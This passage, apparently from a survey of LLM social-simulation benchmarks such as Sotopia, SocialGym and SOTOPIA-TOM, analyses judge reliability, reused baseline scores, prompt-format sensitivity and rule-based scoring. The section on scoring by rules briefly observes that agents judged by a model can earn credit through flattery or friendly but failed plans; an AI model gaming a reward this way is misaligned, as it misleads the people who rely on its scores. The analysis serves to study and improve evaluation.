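| Sotopia-hard | 20 tasks | 70 tasks, each run twice with GPT-4o | 14 scenarios with 10 pairings each |

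Zhou and colleagues ran the agents at a temperature of 1 but the judge at 0, to keep the scoring stable. The AMPO paper also sets the judge to 0 but sets the agents to 0.7, which makes the agents' wording somewhat more predictable. It runs each task twice with GPT-4o so that each agent speaks first once.

Zhou and colleagues also named dated versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to make their results easier to repeat. Many later papers name the judge only as "GPT-4o". A company can change the model behind that name, so two papers that name the same judge may have used different models. Scores depend heavily on the judge, as AMPO's test with three judges showed, and on the partner. In the AMPO paper, untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.91 on goal when paired with a copy of itself and 6.71 when paired with GPT-4o.

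### Several sets called Sotopia-hard

The 20 tasks in the original Sotopia-hard may have come from 14 scenarios. Later researchers may have used all five of Sotopia's character pairs for each scenario, which would give 70 tasks. If so, the larger set is probably a little easier, because it includes pairs that the original set left out.

The 140 episodes in Yu and colleagues' version may come from the same 70 tasks, each run twice with the sides swapped, as in AMPO's tests. The two papers do differ on the full set, where Yu and colleagues ran 180 episodes and the AMPO paper describes 900 for each agent paired with GPT-4o.

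The larger sets give more reliable averages than 20 tasks do, but by less than the number of episodes suggests. Episodes from one scenario tend to have similar scores, since some scenarios are harder than others. If each scenario has m episodes and their scores have a correlation of ρ, then n episodes contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.3. The 70 tasks, with five per scenario, are then worth about 32 independent episodes, and 140 episodes with ten per scenario are worth only about 38. Adding new scenarios would help more than adding new pairs of characters. The problem is smaller when two models play the same tasks, because much of a scenario's difficulty cancels out in the difference between them.

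### Two ranges for the financial score

The original scoring scheme rates financial benefit from −5 to 5, but the AMPO paper lists the range as 0 to 10, which changes the possible range of the overall score. With the original range, the seven scores add up to between −30 and 40, so their average, the overall score, lies between about −4.29 and 5.71. With the AMPO paper's range, they add up to between −25 and 45, and the overall score lies between about −3.57 and 6.43. Both ends move up by about 0.71 points, which is nearly the whole gap between the overall scores of GPT-4 and Llama-2 in 2023.

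Scores wouldn't necessarily rise by 0.71, because a judge would probably give 0 on either scale to an agent that gained and lost nothing. The difference would mainly affect agents that lose money. An agent that deserves a −3 on the original scale can't score below 0 on the other, which raises its overall score by 0.43. By comparison, AMPO's overall score on Sotopia-hard was only 0.13 higher than GRPO's when each agent played a copy of itself.

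The 0 to 10 range may be a mistake in the description. The AMPO paper refers readers to the original study for the scoring prompts, and those use −5 to 5. It's unclear from the paper alone which range the judge received, so its overall scores are safer to compare with each other than with those in other papers. The goal score is unaffected because it runs from 0 to 10 in both papers.

### The same baseline scores in several papers

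Identical scores in two papers in this field may be copied rather than independently reproduced. Yu and colleagues compare their agent with seven others, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and give four scores for each. All 28 scores match those in the AMPO paper to the second decimal place, although the two papers describe different numbers of episodes on the full set. Because the agents choose words at random, separate experiments would almost never match this closely, so the scores most likely come from a single set of experiments. Yu and colleagues knew the AMPO paper, since they discuss its results.

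A third paper, *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, gives o1, DeepSeek-R1 and untrained Qwen2.5-7B exactly the same goal scores on Sotopia-hard as the AMPO paper. GPT-4's scores in *SOTOPIA-π* likewise seem to come from the original study.

Reusing published scores saves money and is fine if the settings match, but it weakens close comparisons. For example, Yu and colleagues' agent led GPT-4o by only 0.20 points on Sotopia-hard. GPT-4o was also both the partner and the judge, so if the two scores come from different experiments, a different version of GPT-4o could explain some of that lead. Yu and colleagues call their lead over the other agents statistically significant in a paired test, which compares two agents task by task. For that test, they would have needed the individual scores behind the AMPO paper's results, not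 just the published averages.

### An independent rebuild of Sotopia

In *Shachi* (2025), Kuroki, Tian and colleagues rebuilt Sotopia and nine other simulations in a common software framework. They had no part in the original Sotopia study. To check their version, they ran it and the original code with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and collected 30 samples from each.

A normal significance test can't show that two programs give the same results, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample was too small. Kuroki and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. They decided that a difference of up to 0.20 points wouldn't matter, then checked whether the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely between −0.20 and 0.20. It did for all seven dimensions:

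| Dimension | Original code | Shachi | 90% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 8.763 | 8.715 | −0.149 to 0.053 |
| Believability | 9.690 | 9.671 | −0.075 to 0.036 |
| Knowledge | 5.959 | 5.956 | −0.181 to 0.176 |
| Relationship | 3.551 | 3.525 | −0.132 to 0.080 |
| Financial benefit | 0.701 | 0.692 | −0.069 to 0.050 |
| Secret | −0.027 | −0.033 | −0.027 to 0.015 |
| Social rules | −0.035 | −0.030 | −0.009 to 0.020 |

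This is good evidence that others can rebuild Sotopia's software from the published work without changing its average scores. The test is weak for secrets, though, because the secret scores are so close to zero. If agents in the new version had leaked five times as much, their average would have been about −0.135, and the two versions would probably still have counted as equivalent.

The test also doesn't show that anyone can reproduce the scores published in 2023, because both programs ran a newer model. Kuroki and colleagues compared their version with the original results in a separate experiment with GPT-4. They say the setup strictly followed the original, but they list a temperature of 0 instead of 1 and 200 scenarios instead of 90. The 200 may be the number of episodes, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess.

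Scores also vary when nothing changes. In the 30 samples, the original code's goal scores had a standard deviation of 0.239. Each sample is presumably an average over a batch of episodes, since single episodes would vary far more. If so, two batches from the same program would differ by about 0.27 points on average, more than Yu and colleagues' lead over GPT-4o. Averages over larger batches would vary less.

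### Changing the prompt, temperature, model and memory

Kuroki and colleagues then changed the settings in their version of Sotopia. They ran three trials for each combination, and the table gives the average and standard deviation:

| Model | Temperature | Prompt | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5 | Standard | 8.62 ± 0.37 | 3.36 ± 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | Standard | 8.60 ± 0.39 | 3.54 ± 0.58 |
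| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5 | Told to be stubborn | 8.08 ± 0.14 | 2.80 ± 0.27 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.0 | Standard | 8.67 ± 0.02 | 2.88 ± 0.28 |

Temperature made little difference to the averages, which suggests that AMPO's use of 0.7 in its tests, rather than the original study's 1, is not a serious problem. Telling the agents to be stubborn lowered both scores by more than half a point. With only three trials and such a large spread, neither fall is statistically significant at the 5% level, although Kuroki and colleagues call the fall in the relationship score clear. The comparison with Gemini is harder to interpret because the temperature changed along with the model.

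An experiment on memory gave a more surprising result. In Shachi, the program sends an agent only the latest message, and the agent has to store the rest of the conversation itself. Kuroki and colleagues took agents built for other simulations, some with little or no memory, and had them play Sotopia using GPT-4o. The agent with no memory averaged 8.85 on goal, compared with 9.12 for the agent that kept the full history. But the agent with no memory scored slightly higher overall, at 4.26 compared with 4.20, when the score was calculated from all seven dimensions.

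Kuroki and colleagues suggest that the agent without memory went for immediate gains at the expense of its goal. But the differences are small, and the paper gives no spread for this experiment, so chance could explain them. The agent's score of 8.85 out of 10 is also concerning, because an agent that can't remember its own last offer should be bad at haggling over a chair. Either most of the tasks need very little memory or the judge is missing the mistakes.

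### When the format of a prompt changes the result

Kuroki and colleagues' stubbornness instruction was meant to change the agents' behavior. Reproducibility is a harder problem when a change that looks trivial has a large effect. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, a position paper (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026), tested for such effects with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game about cooperation. In each of ten rounds, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that agent gets 5 points and the other gets none.

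Ye, Cao and colleagues told agents that they were strategic players who wanted to maximise their own points. They wrote this description as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table, intending all three to mean the same. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, but shifted another model's by only 1. A researcher who tested one model with one format could have concluded that language models are naturally cooperative or naturally selfish.

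*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, examines what happens when sensitive agents play each other. GPT-5.2 first played against simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the opponent's last move. Switching the prompt from the paragraph to the bullet list changed its cooperation by an average of 27.1 points. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the same switch reduced cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0% (a change of 75.2 points, 95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also reacted more strongly when they played copies of themselves, while DeepSeek-v3.2 reacted less. The larger effect probably arises because both players have the same prompt, so a small push toward defecting affects both, and each then responds to the other's defection.

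Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions posted and replied for 15 rounds. They measured how much agents favored interacting with others who shared their views, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete separation). Rewriting the agents' descriptions from bullet points to prose shifted the score by 0.194 for GPT-5.2 but by only 0.002 for Claude Haiku.

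Neither experiment closely resembles a Sotopia episode. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two agents but no conversation, and the social network is a small simulated society. In Sotopia, an agent has many possible replies and the judge grades the whole conversation, so a slight bias from the prompt may matter less than it would in a choice between two moves. But Sotopia's agents also receive a written description of their character, and in many tests both sides run on the same model with the same kind of prompt. The experiments are therefore a good reason to test Sotopia's results with reformatted character descriptions, but they are not evidence that its rankings would change.

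### Copies of one model as a sample

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a repetition. If eight copies of a model talk to each other, a researcher might treat them as eight independent observations. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested whether this is justified.

The researchers asked eight copies of a Qwen3 model to divide a $10 million budget for community grants. Half received a private document that favoured one set of priorities, and half received one that favoured another. In some runs, the copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, each only with others who had the same document. In other runs, they didn't talk. Before and after, every copy took a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets, and the researchers added up how far its answers had moved on the five personality traits.

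The answers moved by 1.68 points on average in copies that had talked and by 0.76 in copies that hadn't, a difference of 0.92 (p = 0.0008). A second scenario, about a company's budget, gave almost the same difference, 0.91. The effect is consistent across the two scenarios but small, at about 0.18 points per trait.

Most of the effect may have little to do with social contact. In a further set of runs, each copy wrote about the budget on its own for the same number of steps. Its answers moved by 1.45 points, which accounts for 75% of the difference in the first scenario. The figure for the second scenario was 78%. In both scenarios, the remaining difference between talking and writing alone could be due to chance. Writing a lot about a subject seems to be enough to shift a model's later answers.

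Copies' scores on a personality test can change without the copies becoming dependent on each other. A more direct measure of dependence is the correlation between copies from the same run, which is positive when they resemble each other more than copies from different runs do. This correlation ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, depending on the scenario and on whether the copies had talked. At 0.129, eight copies are worth about four independent ones, by the formula given earlier for scenarios. At −0.079, there is no sign that copies from the same run were more alike.

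Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each interacting group as one observation, however many agents it contains. This is sound statistical practice even if agents' results within a group are sometimes only weakly dependent, because researchers can't know how strong the dependence is in advance. The groups Zheng and colleagues studied were larger and talked for much longer than the two agents in a Sotopia episode, so the size of the effect may differ, but the same principle applies. An episode produces scores for both agents, and these are linked. When one agent sells a chair to the other, for example, a price that pleases the buyer disappoints the seller. A study with 450 episodes therefore has at most 450 observations, not 900.

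The study also shows how easily model versions get mixed up. In its tests of other models, the DeepSeek runs with conversation used a different model name from the runs without it, and the researchers hadn't recorded the exact versions. Part of the difference between the two conditions could therefore come from the model rather than the conversation.

### Proposed remedies and how far researchers follow them

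The oldest proposal made specifically for these simulations is the simulation card from *Is this the real life?* (2024), a form for declaring what each agent could see. It would help most with differences that don't show in the results, such as whether an agent knew its partner's secret. The card doesn't seem to have become standard practice. The AMPO paper and Yu and colleagues describe many of their settings, but each spreads them across several appendices in its own format, which makes them hard to compare.

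Repeated runs are more common, but papers often leave out the spread between them. The AMPO paper averages its main results over four runs and reports that they are statistically significant, but its main table gives only the averages. Yu and colleagues' paper presents its main results the same way. Readers can't tell from these tables whether a 0.1-point lead is larger than the normal variation between runs. Kuroki and colleagues give standard deviations, which are often as large as the differences they discuss.

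Ye and colleagues go further in their position paper and propose robustness audits, in which researchers vary the choices that shouldn't matter and report which results still hold. They say the amount of checking should depend on the claim. If a simulation is only meant to suggest an idea for further study, its result needs to hold up beyond a single prompt, random seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs checks on the agents' descriptions, their memory and the rules of interaction. Policy advice needs the most checking. The paper also provides an audit card for recording what a study varied and what it left untested. Ye and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the field still had no shared standard for how much evidence each kind of claim needs, and that few studies make such checks.

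Most of these papers come with public code, where readers can check details that the text leaves open, such as the range of the financial score. Publishing the transcripts too would let others score old episodes with a new judge without rerunning a model that its maker may have withdrawn.

A basic audit of a Sotopia ranking wouldn't take especially many episodes. Three formats for the character descriptions, two temperatures and two partners make 12 combinations. Running each combination once on the 70 hard tasks takes 840 episodes per model, fewer than the 900 that the AMPO paper describes for one agent on the full set with GPT-4o.

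## Later designs: groups, linked episodes and games scored by rules

Careful reporting makes Sotopia's scores easier to repeat, but they still come from a judge rating two agents in one short conversation. Some later benchmarks put more agents into the conversation, one gives the agents a shared past, and another replaces the judge with the rules of a game.

### Scenes from film and television

GPT-4 wrote most of Sotopia's scenarios from short dataset entries. *AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) started instead from scripts, including those of *Friends*, *Harry Potter* and *The Social Network*. GPT-4o split the scripts into scenes, inferred each character's goals, and replaced details that might identify the source. This produced 245 templates with open slots for characters, and filling each template with five different casts gave 1,225 scenarios.

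A scene can have more than two characters, and a character can have several goals. The agents speak in random order for about 15 turns. Afterwards, the agent itself, the other agents and three outside judges each give a yes-or-no answer on whether the agent achieved each goal, and the judges' majority vote gives the main score. In 363 scenarios, some characters also have private information. The other agents answer multiple-choice questions that directly test whether they know this information, which Sotopia measures only through its knowledge score.

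When GPT-4o played every character, it achieved 88.4% of its goals and answered 76.9% of the questions correctly. On a sample of 100 questions, it chose the right answer 62% of the time before anyone had spoken, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The conversation therefore added only about 15 points, though this is approximate because the two figures cover different sets of questions. Llama-2-7b did no better after the conversation than before it.

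A high score on these questions is also ambiguous. Agents are instructed to hide their secrets, so when one model plays every character, it can score well either because it is good at guessing secrets or because it is bad at hiding them. Mou and colleagues partly separated these explanations by pairing different models. GPT-4o was good at both guessing and hiding, while most models were poor at hiding.

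AgentSense gives no partial credit, so if one camper gets the blanket for half the night, a judge has to call that a success or a failure. Judges can disagree widely about such cases. GPT-4o scored Llama-2-13b as achieving 17% of its goals, while Llama-3-70b scored it at 72%. On 584 goals that people had checked, GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs 82% of the time and Llama-3-70b's matched 74% of the time. Even so, AgentSense is useful as a second source of scenarios, and Wang and colleagues used it as an outside test for their trained agents.

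### Forty episodes with the same partner

Two characters described as friends in Sotopia have no shared past. Goel and Zhu, whose checklist made the judge stricter about believability, added one by having the same pair play 40 episodes in a row. The relationship stays the same, but each episode has a new scenario and new goals. Some episodes are connected, so a character who has already given money to one charity, for instance, may resist an appeal for another.

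The agents received either the complete record of every earlier episode or a summary of each one. The summaries were 200 to 300 words long and covered what happened, which negotiating tactics were useful, and what the agent had learned about the other character.

When agents had complete records of earlier episodes, goal and believability scores fell over the chain for GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3.1, with GPT-4o's falling the most. The agents confused their current goals with old ones, and sometimes confused themselves with their partner. When they had summaries instead, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 stayed close to the maximum throughout, while Llama-3.1's still declined somewhat.

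Most episodes didn't require the agents to use what they remembered, so this recovery doesn't show that they were doing so. Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five more scenarios that build on earlier ones. In one, two friends are on opposing teams at a trivia night, and one wants the answer to an important question from the other. In an earlier episode, their positions were reversed. A human player mentioned having helped the friend then, and got the answer.

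On these five scenarios, the models' goal scores dropped sharply, to between 6.6 and 6.9, while people's stayed steady. GPT-4o scored 5.9 without memory and 6.9 with summaries of its history, still below people's scores.

Memory may not explain all of the drop. The new scenarios contain sharp conflicts, such as one friend wanting to watch a comedy and the other a thriller, which would be hard even for two characters who had never met. The human results are the best evidence that the agents could have used the history better. But those results come from only five scenarios, and the people played against a model, which may have been easier to persuade than another person.

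The chain of episodes also captures only part of what makes a relationship continue. If one friend deceives the other in the third episode, they are still labelled friends in the fourth. The deception affects later episodes only if the other agent's memory includes it and that agent acts on it.

### Groups with facts to share and facts to withhold

In a group, an agent has to decide whom to tell as well as what to say. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends Sotopia's software so that agents can speak to everyone or send private messages to particular colleagues. The benchmark has 160 workplace scenarios, each with three to five agents who hold different facts. Each agent's instructions list which facts to share and which to withhold, and mark whether each fact is suitable for the whole group or only for a private message. In one scenario, a manager, a human-resources officer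 and a finance officer plan redundancies, and the human-resources officer has to help without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave.

There are four measures, each from 0 to 1:

- *disclosure:* whether agents give the right facts to the right people through the right channel;
- *inquiry:* whether they ask the right colleague for the facts they lack;
- *efficiency:* how early they obtain those facts;
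- *privacy violations:* how often they leak something seriously confidential.

For each fact, the disclosure score compares the deliveries that should have happened with those that did. If E is the set of correct combinations of recipient and channel, and A is the set that actually occurred, then

disclosure = (number of combinations in both E and A) / (number in either)

Suppose the human-resources officer should tell the fact only to the finance officer, in private. Privately telling the manager too would make one of the two combinations correct, so the score would be 1/2. Announcing the fact to everyone would use the wrong channel for both recipients, so the score would be 0.

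Lower is better for privacy violations and higher is better for the other three measures. A combined score for each scenario therefore reverses the privacy measure, so that 1 means no leaks, and takes the geometric mean of the four numbers (the fourth root of their product). A zero on any measure makes the whole score zero, so an agent that leaks everything scores zero however quick it is.

YS and colleagues tested six models with several kinds of prompt. One, called a coach, uses a separate call to the same model before each turn to write a note on what the other agents know and want. In another, the agent keeps a record of the others' beliefs and updates it as they talk. The table compares these with a plain prompt.

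| Model and prompt | Disclosure | Inquiry | Efficiency | Privacy violations | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, plain | 0.751 | 0.216 | 0.981 | 0.081 | 0.526 |
| GPT-5, coach | 0.776 | 0.288 | 0.986 | 0.055 | 0.621 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 0.438 | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.092 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4o, belief record | 0.542 | 0.274 | 0.447 | 0.027 | 0.402 |

GPT-5 with a coach scored 0.621, the best result for any model. With both kinds of help, GPT-4o shared more of what it should while leaking less. Thinking about the other agents seems to have mattered in itself. When GPT-4o kept an equally long record of its own plans instead, its combined score was 0.329.

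Inquiry was the weakest measure for nearly every model and prompt. In about 80% of the failures, the agent never asked for the missing fact. YS and colleagues conclude that models struggle to turn a broad objective into a specific question, but the measure may exaggerate the problem. Agents get no credit for facts they receive without asking, and they tended to share what they could in the first few rounds, so there was often little reason to ask. GPT-5's efficiency was almost perfect, which means its agents usually got what they needed early.

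The benchmark still depends on a judge, GPT-5.2, which also wrote and corrected the scenarios. But the judge has a fairly narrow task, which is to check whether a particular fact reached a particular person. Two of the researchers reviewed its decisions on 30 transcripts and found 94.7% of them correct. The drawback of this precision is that the agents need less judgment than people do. They are given a list of who should know, which a person who hears about a colleague's illness would have to work out.

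### Twenty-two games with a winner

*SocialGym*, by Keyu He, Xuhui Zhou and Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon, takes the judge out of the scoring altogether. It extends Sotopia's software to more players and to games with phases, such as the nights and days of Werewolves. At the end, a program applies the rules to decide each player's score. The 22 games fall into five families:

- six *normal-form* games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players choose moves at the same time and mostly can't talk;
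- four *economic* games about sharing, bargaining or trading;
- four *bluffing* games, such as Liar's Dice, in which players hide cards, dice or goods;
- six *hidden-role* games, such as Werewolves, in which players secretly belong to opposing teams;
- two *social-strategy* games, Survivor and Dead Last, in which players form alliances and vote each other out.

Ten models took part: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and seven open models from the Gemma and Qwen families with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. None is among the strongest models of 2026. They played 4,588 episodes in a round-robin tournament, in which every model plays every game in every role, but only against the others. Unlike in many Sotopia results, a model's score doesn't depend on a single choice of partner.

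### How the ratings work

SocialGym ranks the models with Elo-type ratings, which come from chess. A rating has meaning only in comparison with another. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Suppose A beats B in three out of four games. The odds are 3 to 1, which is a gap of 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. If B also beats C in three out of four, B is 191 points above C. A is then 382 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten, even if they have never played each other.

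SocialGym compares each pair of players in an episode who are run by different models and are not teammates. The player with the higher score wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each. A program then finds the ratings that best fit all the results at once, with the average fixed at 1000, so unlike in chess, the order of the games doesn't affect the ratings.

The prediction about A and C assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale. It would fail if C had a style that troubled A in particular. He, Zhou and Sap checked for this by taking each model's results against stronger, similar and weaker opponents and comparing them with the results the ratings predicted. In 21 of 25 cases, the actual and predicted results were within two percentage points of each other.

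### No model led every game

Only the 18 competitive games count toward the overall rating. These are the ratings for five of the ten models:

| Model | Overall | Normal-form | Economic | Bluffing | Hidden-role | Social strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1122 | 1123 | 1163 | 1082 | 1139 | 1110 |
| GPT-4o | 1066 | 1020 | 983 | 1055 | 1115 | 1013 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1019 | 1000 | 1011 | 954 | 1053 | 999 |
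| Gemma3-4B | 955 | 1055 | 1000 | 1019 | 903 | 963 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 922 | 975 | 1016 | 1003 | 857 | 944 |

GPT-5-mini is 200 points above Qwen3-1.7B overall, so it should win about 76% of their matches. It also leads in all five families, but no model is best in every individual game and role. In Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage missions, GPT-5-mini was the best model against the spies but only average as a spy.

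Below first place, the ranking of models varies by game family. Gemma3-27B is much better than Gemma3-4B in hidden-role games but clearly worse in bluffing games. Hidden-role games make up 43% of the competitive episodes, and their ranking is very close to the overall one.

Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three games. In the Minority Game, players try to pick the less popular option, and no strategy does much better than choosing at random. In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants can smuggle goods past an inspector and offer bribes. Qwen3-1.7B hardly ever smuggled, and as inspector it searched 84% of the bags that came with a bribe.

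The third game, Insider, shows that a player can win by playing badly, even when the rules determine the winner without error. The group looks for a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, then tries to identify the one player who already knew it. Qwen3-1.7B's questions were so poor that the insider usually had to give the word away to keep the group from failing. This made the insider easy to spot, and Qwen3-1.7B's team caught it in 76% of the games in which someone found the word. GPT-5-mini's team found the word together and caught the insider in only 26% of such games.

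### Secrets that come out in discussion

In Chameleon, four players know a secret word and the fifth, the Chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a clue, and then they discuss who the Chameleon is. The four have to prove to each other that they know the word without revealing it. Five of the ten models sometimes gave the word itself as their clue, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in every game. In Spyfall, a similar game about a secret location, six models named the location outright in 19% to 82% of their games.

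The strongest models made the same mistake later in the game. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as a clue, but they named it during the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. In one game, the players hinted at rugby with clues such as "scrum" and "lineout", and then one of them explained in front of the Chameleon that the clues all pointed to rugby. A caught Chameleon guessed the word 63% of the time when a player had named it in the discussion, compared with 15% otherwise. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they include no warning that the Chameleon can read what the players write.

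These leaks show what rules can add. Sotopia's judge seems to miss some leaks that people notice. A program that searches the discussion for the secret word will find it every time it appears, although it can't detect a hint that is too obvious.

Talking also matters a great deal in some of these games, so they test communication as well as calculation. When He, Zhou and Sap removed the discussion from Werewolves, GPT-5-mini's win rate as the villagers fell from 96% to 30%. Giving each player a private turn to reason instead didn't help, so the advantage came from what the players told each other.

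### Comparing the judge with the rules

Because the games have known winners, they can be used to check Sotopia's judge. *SocialGym* had Qwen3.8-27B score every player in every episode with SOTOPIA-Eval. The competitive games produced 15,501 pairs of players who had finished the same episode with different results. The player with the better result had the higher overall score in 92.5% of these pairs, counting tied scores as half, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models' average scores also ranked them almost exactly as the Elo ratings did, with a correlation of 0.98.

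This agreement is much weaker support for the judge than it seems, because the transcript included the game's outcome. A player's goal is usually to win, so a judge with access to the result can hardly get the goal scores wrong. Without the goal dimension, agreement fell to 81.0%.

Even the 81.0% may be too high, because a judge that can see who won may score the winner higher on everything, including how naturally it behaved and how much it learned. A fairer test would cut each transcript just before the result and check whether the judge could still identify the better player. Until someone runs that test, the comparison shows only that the judge can turn a known result into a sensible score. Most of Sotopia's scenarios have no known result, so the judge has to work out who did well from the conversation alone.

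### What rules gain and what they leave out

Scoring by rules avoids a judge's main weaknesses. A program gives the same answer every time and no extra credit for long or polite replies. Sotopia-style judges gave high goal scores to agents whose conversations were friendly but whose plans didn't work, an error a program can't make. Rules could also provide a safer reward for training, since an agent can't raise its score through flattery.

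An agent can still learn to win without becoming more socially skilled in general. He, Zhou and Sap had GPT-5-mini play Werewolves against itself ten times and write advice for later games. With this advice in its prompt, its win rate as the werewolves rose from 37% to 67%. But the same method barely helped in two other games, and advice drawn from several games at once brought no clear improvement.

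A more basic difficulty is that winning a game is different from treating people well and sometimes conflicts with it. In SocialGym's bargaining game, two players split ten tokens, and if one rejects the other's offer, both get nothing for that round. The player with more tokens at the end wins. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76%. Outside a game, someone offered four tokens or nothing might sensibly take the four. In SocialGym's game, accepting four puts the player behind, so the rating rewards a refusal that leaves both players with fewer tokens.

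The problem is worse in games meant to test cooperation. In a standard public goods game, players pay into a common pot that benefits everyone equally, so those who pay in least finish ahead of the rest of their group. SocialGym reports how often each model scored higher than the others in its game. Gemma3-4B won 0% of these comparisons, perhaps only because it was the most generous. SocialGym keeps these results out of the overall rating and notes that they don't measure joint success.

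Deception also carries no social penalty. A werewolf does nothing wrong by lying to a villager, and the two have no relationship to maintain after the game. The judge therefore evidently had little kindness or tact to assess. Across all 22 games, every model averaged 0.0 for social rules, and the averages for relationship ranged only from −0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −5 to 5.

Relationships still play some part in the games. The Prisoner's Dilemma lasts five rounds, so a player who betrays the other can lose by it in later rounds. In Survivor, a jury vote decides the winner, so a finalist may need the goodwill of players it helped to remove. But these relationships last for only one episode, and goodwill counts only as a means of winning. *SocialGym* itself lists resolving a disagreement and building long-term trust as examples of interactions that a win or loss can't capture.

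Rules can at least score cooperation properly if the players win or lose together. *SANZARU* (Li, An and Du, 2026) divides the job of defusing a bomb among three agents. One can see the bomb but can't hear, one has the manual but can communicate only through gestures, and one can cut the wires but can't see. If the third agent cuts the right wire, all three succeed. Seven models succeeded in 49% of 1,512 episodes. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90% of the puzzles when a single agent had all the information and the cutters, but only 41% as a team of three, so most of its difficulty was in working together.

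This avoids rewarding selfishness, but it does so by removing the conflict. The three agents all want the same thing, so unlike the two campers, they don't have to persuade, refuse or give way. A program could record which camper ends the night with the blanket, or whether they agreed to take turns. Someone would still have to read the conversation, or ask the campers, to find out whether one of them felt bullied into it.
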